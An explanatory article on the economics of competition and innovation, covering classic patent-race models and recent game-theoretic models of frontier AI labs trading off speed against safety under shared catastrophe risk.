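# Does free-market competition speed up or hold back transformative technologies?

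## The question and the economic ideas behind it

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy or human life as much as industrialisation did. The two main candidates are advanced artificial intelligence and human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond the healthy norm, for example by selecting or editing embryos. Competing private firms do much of the work on both. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether firms invent more with competition or without it. A separate political argument is about what a society could do to delay or prevent a technology.

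Three claims recur in that political argument. The first, which many people hold, is that market rivalry brings transformative technologies sooner, because a firm pursuing profit cannot risk waiting. The second is that rivalry also divides power, because many developers check one another and prevent the rise of a dominant actor, a firm or state whose lead is so large and lasting that rivals cannot constrain it. The third is that only a repressive state, one that uses surveillance, censorship or force to stop people doing or learning something, could keep a profitable technology from arriving. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave roughly this reply when the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research. People often hold all three views, but none of them implies another. For example, someone may consistently believe that rivalry speeds AI up but concentrates it in a few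 hands, or that rivalry speeds it up but ordinary law could slow it down.

"Competition" can mean rivalry for customers or rivalry to be first with an invention, and a firm may face one without the other. A company that sells the only treatment for a disease has no rival for its patients, but several laboratories may be racing it to develop the next treatment.

### Four things that rivalry can change

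Most obviously, competition might change the arrival date, the year in which somebody first has a working version of the technology. It might also change the direction of research, meaning which possible versions firms pursue or neglect. It may make firms more or less careful, for instance in testing a product before they sell it. Competition also affects who controls the technology once it exists.

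Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Two rival AI companies might reach a given capability in the same year as a single company would have, but with half the testing. Competing embryo-screening firms might bring forward tests for height without speeding up tests for rare diseases. Earlier arrival is also not always better. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that weaker patent rights reduce competition and so lead firms to postpone patenting. They calculate that weakening these rights may raise welfare by 46 per cent over the status quo.

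### Profit as the reward for invention

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the belief that progress is best served by perfect competition, in which many small firms sell the same product at cost. He granted perfect competition most of its textbook virtues in an industry where nothing changes, but he thought that capitalism never stands still. New products, methods and forms of organisation keep destroying the old ones, a process he named creative destruction. He argued that the competition that matters comes from these innovations, and that even the prospect of it keeps a businessman alert when he has no current rivals.

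Schumpeter's case for market power starts from the fact that an inventor spends first and earns later. Suppose that research on a new technology costs 50 and that a firm with sole use of the technology can earn 100 from it. If rivals can copy the invention on the day it appears, prices fall to cost, the firm cannot recover the 50, and nobody does the research. Schumpeter therefore held that new methods and products are hardly conceivable if competition is perfect and immediate from the start. Patents, secrecy and a period of high prices protect the inventor's reward. He compared such restrictions to brakes, which allow a car to travel faster than it otherwise would. Economists now use the term "Schumpeterian effect" for the weaker incentive to innovate when competition cuts an inventor's expected profit.

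He also thought large firms were better placed to pay for research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, point out that this argument depends on financial markets working badly, since otherwise a small firm with a profitable idea could borrow or sell shares. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, gives the argument much less weight now that venture capital is well developed.

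Schumpeter's evidence was historical. Between 1890 and 1929, when the Aluminum Company of America was in practice the only seller of aluminium in the United States, the metal's price fell to about 12 per cent of its 1890 level and output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. So a firm without direct rivals can improve quickly, but this case cannot show whether several aluminium makers would have improved faster. Schumpeter complained that his critics assumed competing firms would have done as well, though he admitted that nobody can run a controlled experiment on an economy to find out.

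### Why a monopolist may be slower

Twenty years later, Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared what an invention is worth to a firm that already dominates its market with what it is worth to one that does not. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from the old technology and would earn 100 from the new one, so it gains 40 by inventing. A new entrant has no earlier profit to lose, so it would gain the full 100. If the research costs 50, the entrant goes ahead and the monopolist does not. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had.

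Arrow worked this out for an invention that lowers the cost of making an existing product. He assumed that the inventor can charge others for using it and that the monopolist has no fear of entry. An invention is "drastic" if it cuts costs so far that the inventor can set the price a monopolist would choose and producers using the old method still cannot undercut it. Only a drastic invention brings the entrant the whole 100. After a smaller improvement, competition from the old method limits the price and the inventor earns less, perhaps 70. Arrow proved that the entrant still has more to gain than the monopolist. If the old cost per unit is c and the new one is c′, the inventor in a competitive industry earns c − c′ on every unit the industry sells. The monopolist gains less than c − c′ on each unit it sells, and it sells fewer units because it keeps its price high.

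Arrow showed that the ratio between the two incentives shrinks as the invention grows. If the monopolist still earns 60 but the new technology is worth 1,000, the monopolist gains 940 and the entrant 1,000, a difference that would rarely affect the decision to invest. For a technology on the scale of industrialisation, existing profits would hold an incumbent back only if they were enormous too. The replacement effect probably matters more for the many modest steps towards such a technology than for the last one.

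Arrow also expected private enterprise to spend too little on research, even under competition, because research is risky, its results leak to others, and charging for knowledge restricts its use. The shortfall is worst for basic research, most of which took place outside industry in his day, through universities, governments and private individuals. He also suspected a bias against major inventions. When an invention is large enough to bring prices down, buyers receive a share of the benefit that the inventor cannot collect. He observed that nobody can rank the possible approaches to a problem well at the outset, so it is better to try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Independent rivals naturally try a variety of approaches, but they have reason to hide their results from each other, and every project needs those results to judge which approaches to drop.

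Later theorists found conditions under which Arrow's ranking fails, and *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys them. When the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper process, a monopolist can sell both the old and new versions to different kinds of customer, and may gain more from the new product than an entrant who has nothing else to sell. The inventor's legal rights matter even more. If several firms can each invent and use the same process, every additional firm tends to reduce the share of sales over which the others can recover their costs, and the advantage returns to large firms in concentrated industries.

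Shapiro regards the two positions as compatible, and the running example suggests why. Arrow's point concerns the 60, because the less a firm already earns, the more it gains by inventing. Schumpeter's concerns the 100, which must last long enough, despite imitation, to repay the research. Competition before an invention therefore strengthens the incentive to invent, while competition right after it weakens that incentive. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002) found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased, which fits this account.

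### The fear of losing a monopoly

A monopolist who compares 100 with 60 assumes that nobody else will invent the technology if it doesn't. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption. In their model, as Gilbert later described it, a monopolist and an entrant compete for a patent, and whoever spends more is certain to get it, much as in an auction. The monopolist can no longer keep its 60, because either it or the entrant will own the new technology.

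If the invention is drastic, a monopolist that loses the patent earns nothing, so it has 100 at stake, as much as the entrant. Suppose instead that the old technology can still compete, and that an entrant with the patent would earn 70 while the former monopolist kept 10. Their combined 80 is less than the 100 a single seller could make, because they take customers from each other. The entrant will pay up to 70 for the patent, but the monopolist will outbid it, because winning means earning 100 instead of 10 and is therefore worth up to 90.

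| Situation | Monopolist's gain from inventing | Entrant's gain from inventing |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic invention, no threat to the monopolist | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 |
| Drastic invention, rival certain to invent otherwise | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 |
| Old technology still competes, rival certain to invent otherwise | 100 − 10 = 90 | 70 |

This matters for the claim that rivalry divides power, because rivalry can speed up a technology without spreading control of it. In the last row, the threat of a competitor makes the leading firm spend more than twice what it would have spent without that threat, so the technology may well come sooner, but the leading firm still controls it.

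However, the result needs strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists: the biggest spender wins with near certainty, the patent shuts out everything except the old technology, there is no other way into the market, the entrant cannot make a deal with the incumbent, and the incumbent has no competitors.

### Chance, and costs that fall on others

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, disputed the auction picture because spending on research makes a discovery more likely but does not guarantee one. The usual measure of this likelihood is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year has about a 63 per cent chance of success within ten years and an average wait of ten years. The rates of independent projects add up, so a second identical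 laboratory raises the total to 20 per cent and cuts the average wait to five years. This is the simplest reason for expecting rivals to make a technology arrive sooner, but it holds only if the newcomer does not cause the first laboratory to spend less.

Uncertainty also brings the replacement effect back. Suppose the invention is drastic and the monopolist thinks there is a one-half chance that a rival will invent anyway. If it does nothing, its expected profit is half of 60, or 30, so inventing gains it 70, which is less than the entrant's 100. If the old technology can compete, then with the figures used above, the monopolist's gain exceeds the entrant's 70 only if it puts the chance of a rival inventing above 60 per cent. Reinganum concluded that the incumbent would patent the innovation less than half the time, and that persistent monopoly was much less of a worry than the auction argument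 had suggested. Gilbert replies that when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to build examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant.

The later evidence also requires the idea of an externality, which is a gain or loss that falls on people other than whoever causes it, so the person responsible has little reason to count it. A firm that ignores the losses of rivals whose customers it wins has an incentive to do too much research, while ignoring how its discoveries help others make further ones leads it to do too little. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most attempts to measure the two effects find the benefit to other inventors larger. Safety also involves an externality, because a company that skips a test keeps all the time it saves but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Disasters have hazard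 rates too, and competition may raise them even when every firm acts sensibly in its own interest.

These theories were not designed to test the claim about repression, but they suggest several ways to change the pace of invention without it. Governments decide how long patents last, how much basic research to fund, and which firms may merge. In 2004 the United States Federal Trade Commission chose not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies then working on enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Shapiro thinks regulators should presume such a merger will slow research unless the companies can show otherwise. It is harder to say whether these ordinary tools could stop a profitable technology rather than just delay it.

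### What different kinds of evidence can show

Gilbert blames some of the confusion in this field on empirical studies that lump together markets and technologies for which theory predicts opposite results. Each kind of evidence also has limits. Formal models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experimenters can vary rivalry while keeping everything else fixed, which Schumpeter thought impossible, but their subjects are volunteers playing for small sums.

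Statistics across industries cover real firms over many years, but with rather crude measures. Griffith and Van Reenen note that research spending is an input, that patents can range in value from almost nothing to billions, and that productivity growth at most firms reflects the adoption of other people's inventions. Studies of a single industry in which competition suddenly changed come closer to a before-and-after comparison, though there are few of them, and none concerns a technology as general as advanced AI. The most direct evidence about advanced AI is the conduct of AI companies since 2022, which covers only a few years and was recorded largely by the companies themselves. Surveys can measure how many people say they would use or forbid an enhancement, but people may act differently when a clinic offers it at a price.

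The claim about repression depends mostly on political argument and on history. Political writers can explain why a ban might need surveillance to work. Historians can look for states that stopped a technology and examine their methods, though a technology that nobody went on to develop leaves few records.

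## Models of a race between firms for an invention

Economists usually model the rivalry to invent something first as a patent race, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it wins a prize. "Competition" here means that rivalry, except in references to competition for customers.

In the simplest version, N independent firms each have the same constant hazard rate h. The chance that one firm has found nothing after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that all N have found nothing is e^(−Nht). Their combined hazard rate is therefore Nh, and the average wait for the invention is 1/(Nh) years. If h is 0.1 a year, going from one firm to three cuts the average wait from ten years to three years and four months, and raises the chance of an invention within the first year from about 10 per cent to 26 per cent.

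Each extra firm shortens the average wait for the invention by less than the one before it. The third firm cuts 20 months from the wait, but the tenth cuts only about six weeks.

### When firms choose how much to spend

A firm can raise its hazard rate by hiring more researchers, and rivals may change how many it hires. In Loury's model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), each firm makes one payment at the start, which fixes its hazard rate for the whole race. If the prize is V, the discount rate is r and the firms' hazard rates add up to H, a firm with hazard rate h has an expected profit of hV/(r + H) minus its payment.

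Rivals both encourage and discourage a firm's spending on research. A firm on its own will get the prize sooner or later, so extra spending only brings the date forward. Once it has a rival, extra spending also improves its chance of getting the prize at all, but the money is more likely to earn nothing. Loury found that from two firms upwards the discouragement is stronger, so each firm does less research as others join. If firms respond only moderately to one another, the newcomer's research more than makes up for these cuts, and the invention is still expected sooner.

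Lee and Wilde (1980), replying to Loury in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed only how firms in his model pay for research. Each firm pays a fixed starting cost, then pays year by year until one firm succeeds. With this change, each firm does more research as rivals enter.

The reason is that success ends the race, so a firm that wins the prize gives up the value of its place in the race. It therefore raises its hazard rate until the marginal cost of doing so equals the prize minus that value. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and yearly research costs rise with the square of the hazard rate h, scaled so that a lone firm would choose h = 0.1. The lone firm's place is worth 50, so it stops adding effort when the marginal cost reaches 50. With two rivals, the place is worth only 18, so the firm continues until the marginal cost reaches 82.

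The next table uses these figures for Lee and Wilde's version. For Loury's version, it uses the same prize and discount rate, with a single payment that also rises with the square of the hazard rate. With this payment, a lone firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.1.

| Firms | Each firm's hazard rate, Loury | Average wait, Loury | Each firm's hazard rate, Lee and Wilde | Average wait, Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
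| 1 | 0.100 | 10 years | 0.100 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.104 | 4.8 years | 0.146 | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 0.096 | 3.5 years | 0.164 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 0.061 | 1.6 years | 0.190 | 0.5 years |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, points out that firms choose a lump sum in Loury's model and a rate of spending in Lee and Wilde's, so a firm facing more rivals may spend faster but for a shorter time. In the example, when two rivals join, a firm's yearly research spending in Lee and Wilde's model rises from 2.5 to 6.8, but its average total spending falls from 25 to 14.

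Most real research involves both kinds of payment, since a firm must build laboratories at the outset and pay staff until the race ends. Vickers modelled both together and could not establish whether more rivals would lead each firm to spend more or less. He also examined Reinganum's model, in which firms can vary their effort over time and effort keeps rising. He found that effort rises because she set a fixed final date and discounted costs but not the prize. Without these two features, her model gives the same answer as Lee and Wilde's.

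### Why a race can cost too much

Two of Loury's conclusions still hold after Lee and Wilde's change. For any given number of firms, each does more research than is best for society. If research has economies of scale at first, as when a laboratory needs expensive equipment before it can do anything, too many firms enter the race.

Suppose a laboratory costs 20 to set up and then has a hazard rate of 0.1, again with a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 5 per cent.

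| Laboratories | Average wait | Each laboratory's expected winnings | Total left after set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 22.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 2 years | 18.2 | −9.1 |

Firms keep entering as long as they expect to win more than 20, so four enter the race. The third entrant expects to win 28.6, but 22.9 of this comes out of the first two firms' expected winnings. Only 5.7 is new value, which comes from the earlier invention date, and the third firm spends 20 to create it. Firms already in the race have the same incentive to spend more. In the Loury example above, three firms agreeing to maximise their joint return would each choose a hazard rate of about 0.052 instead of 0.096. They would wait more than six years on average instead of three and a half, and after costs they would keep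 67 of the prize instead of 55.

Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, accepts that the race to be first may give capitalism its dynamism but argues that it can also use up most of the gains firms are competing for.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the winner's prize is the whole benefit to society. If the public gained ten times as much as the winner collected, the best number of laboratories would be four or five, about as many as free entry provides. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most measurements indicate too little research. For a technology on the scale of industrialisation, the gains to outsiders could be many times the winner's profit, so these models alone don't show that competing firms spend too much on it.

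### Laggards who give up

When the hazard rate is constant, a firm that has searched for nine years is no closer to success than one that started today. No firm can get ahead of the others, so none has a reason to give up. Vickers concludes that such models are not properly models of races.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let a firm's hazard rate rise with its experience. In their first example, research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both carry on to the end, and one firm starts slightly earlier. If both continue, the early starter is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even if its rival stays too. From then on it will certainly stay, and the late starter can expect only losses. The late starter foresees this and drops out at the very beginning. Even a tiny head start is enough,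 though it leaves the late starter's chance of winning almost as good. The invention therefore comes no sooner than it would with a single firm.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result in a model without chance. Two players take turns to move towards a finishing line and choose how much to spend on each step. Usually one of them can credibly threaten to outdo anything the other might try, so the weaker player stops and the stronger one proceeds at its own pace. A player can be stronger because it is closer to the line, values the prize more, discounts the future less or makes progress more cheaply. The rival can affect the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race.

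Firms that are behind stay in the race when they have a realistic chance of taking the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways they can get that chance. Research may proceed in stages, so that a lucky firm finishes the first stage early and overtakes a more experienced rival. Or a firm may learn of its rival's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and once one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out.

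Later models in which progress depends partly on luck gave a milder version of the same pattern. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader in a two-stage race does more research than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that effort increases as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis has a related model where the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead. In that model, both players slow down markedly once one has a lead, though neither stops entirely. The number of firms in an industry is therefore a poor guide to how fast it progresses unless one also knows how close together they are in the race.

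A firm that already dominates its market may enter a race only to stop someone else from winning. Vickers finds that this gives the firm an extra advantage, which makes its rival more likely to give up. He also notes that the firm may not want to use the invention if it wins. In that case, the product could come late or never, even if the patent came early.

Vickers also considered a series of races. Fierce price competition can produce a dominant firm over time, so rivalry does not always divide power. Suppose one firm makes a product for 10 a unit, its rival makes it for 12, and a new process would cut the cost to 9. If the firms compete fiercely on price, the efficient firm can use the new process to sell at just under 12 and earn almost 3 a unit. The rival, if it had the new process, would have to sell at just under 10 and would earn less than 1. The firm that is already ahead therefore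 has more reason to win the next patent, and its lead grows. When price competition is gentler and both the cost gap and the improvement are small, the firm that is behind has more to gain, and the lead tends to change hands.

### Competition after the invention

Fierce competition for customers can also discourage firms from entering the race. Stiglitz gives an example in which one firm already sells a product, and a second could make it equally cheaply but would have to spend a small sum on entry that it could never recover. If it enters, the two firms undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production, so the second firm loses whatever it spent on entry. It therefore stays out, even if the entry cost is 1 and the monopoly profit is 100, and the first firm keeps charging a monopoly price. In this example, a legal minimum price slightly above the cost of production would increase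 competition, because both firms could earn enough to cover their entry costs. But Stiglitz doubts that such a policy would often be wise in practice.

Firms can rarely recover what they spend on research, so the same reasoning applies to a race. In the laboratory example, four firms entered for a prize of 100, and the average wait for the invention was two and a half years. Now suppose firms expect imitators to appear soon after the invention and push prices down. If this cuts the prize to 45, a single firm would expect to receive 30, but two firms would expect only 18 each, less than the 20 it costs to set up a laboratory. Only one firm enters, and the average wait becomes ten years. If the prize falls to 25, even a single firm would expect less than 17, so none enters.

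Griffith and Van Reenen describe how the effect can work through buyers' tastes. If customers come to see rival products as more interchangeable, profit margins fall, fewer firms can cover their entry costs, and total research declines. They credit Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) with the idea that competition after entry drives out competition before it. In that paper, competition in selling the existing product reduces innovation relative to monopoly, while competition in research increases it, possibly beyond what is best for society. A government that wants an invention sooner might therefore encourage many laboratories to look for it while protecting the winner's profits for a time, much as patents do.

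### Duplicated effort and neglected projects

The formula 1/(Nh) holds only if the firms' chances of success are independent, and they may not be if all the laboratories are trying the same method. In the extreme case, when the method will work depends on one unknown fact about nature, and equally well-funded laboratories would all succeed on the same day. Three of them would then cost three times as much as one and invent no sooner. Vickers studied the cases in between and found that as the uncertainties facing the firms become more alike, fewer firms stay in the race, and those that remain increase their efforts under some conditions but not others.

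Firms could avoid some of this duplication by forming a joint venture. But Vickers finds that established firms may also form one to keep newcomers out, and that this is profitable only if the invention is not a major improvement.

A race can also draw firms towards the wrong projects. Suppose that two firms can each run one project, again with a hazard rate of 0.1 and a discount rate of 5 per cent. One possible invention is worth 100 and another is worth 50. If both firms pursue the more valuable one, each has an expected discounted payoff of 40. A firm that switched to the other would pursue it alone but would expect only 33, so neither switches. Their combined payoff is 80, but it would be 100 if they pursued different inventions. Compared with splitting up, the race halves the average wait for the more valuable invention, from ten years to five, but leaves no one working on the other.

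Firms may also choose the wrong level of risk. Dasgupta and Stiglitz conclude that a market may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, so rivals could rush a safe approach and neglect a riskier one that might achieve more. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, written a few years later, observes that the literature had only partially addressed which strategies to pursue, though it had discussed at length how to allocate money among chosen projects.

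### A known prize, one winner and no harm to outsiders

In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Harris and Vickers, firms know the value of the prize before they start. This assumption is reasonable for a cheaper way to make an existing product, because a firm can estimate the product's sales. It is much less reasonable for a technology with uses nobody has thought of yet. If firms disagree about the value of the prize, the most optimistic may spend heavily while others stay out, and the number of competitors will depend on firms' opinions as much as on their costs.

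These theorists also assume a single winner. Vickers deliberately leaves aside research in which each firm's costs fall gradually with its own efforts and nobody wins or loses outright. Advanced AI may resemble that kind of research more closely, because a developer that comes second can still sell its product. A prize for second place would weaken the incentive to rush but also give firms that are behind a reason to continue.

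In these models, a firm's return is its expected prize minus its research costs, regardless of any damage to others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the classic race models leave out the risk that research causes a disaster for all the firms. In the formulas above, a firm that raised its hazard rate of invention by skipping a safety test would simply be more likely to win.

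## Models of an AI race in which all firms share the danger

Economists and philosophers have also modelled races in which an accident would harm every competitor, including the careful ones. They study how competing to be first affects speed and caution.

An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make its AI less likely to cause a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets the full benefit and the other teams get less, depending on how hostile the teams are. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone gets nothing.

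Suppose two teams know that they are equally skilled, and that a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its precautions just enough to accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster, it is sure to win, and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. Its rival then has the same reason to cut a little further, and this continues until neither takes any precautions. A more skilled team can keep some of its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can rise with the number of teams and their hostility, and that it rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

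### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while devoting more to safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms everyone.

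As in a patent race, a firm that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, and it has more to take when it has more rivals. Suppose that firms start out equally fast and that each one's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. A firm that speeds up by 1 per cent then raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 per cent if there are two firms, and by about 0.9 per cent if there are ten. With ten firms, each also gains less from its own safety spending, because nine times out of ten another firm will build the AGI.

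Each firm therefore moves money from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens even when the industry's total resources stay the same, so splitting one large laboratory into four would bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous.

The critical market size is the number of firms beyond which building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to its builder, and every firm loses 150 if doom occurs, whether or not it took part in the race. If two firms create a 30 per cent risk of doom, the builder's expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If three firms create a 50 per cent risk, it is −25. The expected value is zero at a risk of 40 per cent, so the critical size lies between two and three firms.

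Above that size, each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but all keep racing. In the example, a firm that drops out while a rival goes ahead can expect −75, compared with −25 from winning. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It might help explain why some executives warn about AI while investing heavily in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because rules that also bind their rivals reduce the pressure to cut safety.

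More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This would reduce the risk of doom in the model, but it would also leave fewer firms to check one another.

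### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady rate regardless of what the firms do. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk continues during a pause until safety catches up, because the existing systems are still in use.

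The example below uses these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Yearly growth in a firm's profit from its own development at full speed | 0.30 |
| b | Yearly reduction in that growth caused by its rival's development at full speed | 0.20 |
| g | Speed of safety progress, as a fraction of full development speed | 0.5 |
| r | Yearly discount rate, which must exceed a − b | 0.15 |
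| L | Effective hazard, the constant yearly hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth | varies |

Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and that each earns a profit of 1 a year. An income that starts at 1 and grows at a rate x is worth 1/(r − x) today. If both firms pace forever, each firm's profit grows at g(a − b) and there is no risk of disaster, so pacing is worth

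1/(r − g(a − b)).

If both race forever, profit grows faster, at a − b, but a disaster may end it. A constant hazard reduces the value of future income exactly as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1/(L + r − a + b).

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which means r − g(a − b) < L + r − a + b. The r cancels, and the condition becomes

L > (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the profit growth both firms give up by slowing down together. With a − b = 0.10 and g = 0.5, it equals 0.05, so both firms earn more by pacing if the effective hazard of racing is above 5 per cent a year. If L is 4 per cent, they earn more by racing, even though racing brings a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to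 everyone else.

This comparison of payoffs does not by itself establish when a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each firm controls only its own speed, so both could prefer mutual pacing and still race.

A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens can slow to the speed of safety progress and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)a = 0.15 of profit growth a year, while the rival continues to take its customers at full speed, so it will slow down only if L is above 0.15. If both firms slow down, each gets back (1 − g)b = 0.10 from the other's slower progress, so each gives up only 0.05 on net.

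There are therefore three regions of risk.

| Effective hazard L | Value of pacing forever | Value of racing forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

Below 0.05, pacing cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by racing alone. Between 0.05 and 0.15, a firm will race if it expects its rival to race. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break away, because its rival would start racing at once and its lead would be tiny. Above 0.15, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

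A moderately dangerous technology can therefore turn out worse than a very dangerous one. With L at 0.04, the firms race until a disaster happens, but with L at 0.20 they pace and avoid it. Safety work favours pacing if it raises the threshold faster. For example, with g = 0.8 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the two boundaries fall to 0.02 and 0.06. But if safety work only makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, it lowers L and may bring the race back.

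The outcome also depends on whether the firms start at the threshold. If safety has already fallen far behind, the firms keep racing even when they follow the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to the hazard for too long. So if today's AI is already well beyond what safety research can handle, the model gives less reason to expect voluntary restraint.

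### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay, during which a firm's new capability is invisible to its rival and brings neither profit nor risk. Pacing depends on the threat that a rival will respond to any breakaway by racing, but the rival can respond only after the delay. With a delay of a year and g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. Its rival can race once it finds out, but it can never close the gap if the first firm keeps racing.

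With the figures above and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive. This is almost six years if L is 0.10, but only about one year if L is 0.06. If L is above 0.15, pacing survives any delay, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival races. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models, which would shorten the delay.

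Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the opposite conclusion about information because each team in their model chooses only once. A team can use information to judge how many precautions to drop, but it cannot later respond to what its rivals do. The case for transparency seems stronger in an industry where firms can change course within months.

### How much slower a common rule would be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. The race covers the "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs,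 one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

Gan compares this race with one in which a common rule limits every laboratory's speed. The rule sets the share of computing power used for capability research at the level that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
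|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule cuts research almost to nothing but delays the end of takeoff by only 51 months. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a tiny share of the total is eventually enough to do the same research.

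The laboratories race because they are competing for the prize and because of an externality. A laboratory that speeds up endangers the other two but counts only its own loss. Under the common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points, of which 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the others' losses and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

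The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe probability depends on which of the two forces one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule. If each laboratory must first count all the hazard its research adds, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning.

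If full-speed development carries a lower probability of catastrophe, 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed last. On average, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap.

### One laboratory's restraint, and full openness

Gan calculates that if one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's speed by itself, its rivals cut their research share from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals still compete with each other for the prize, and the slow laboratory is now easier to beat.

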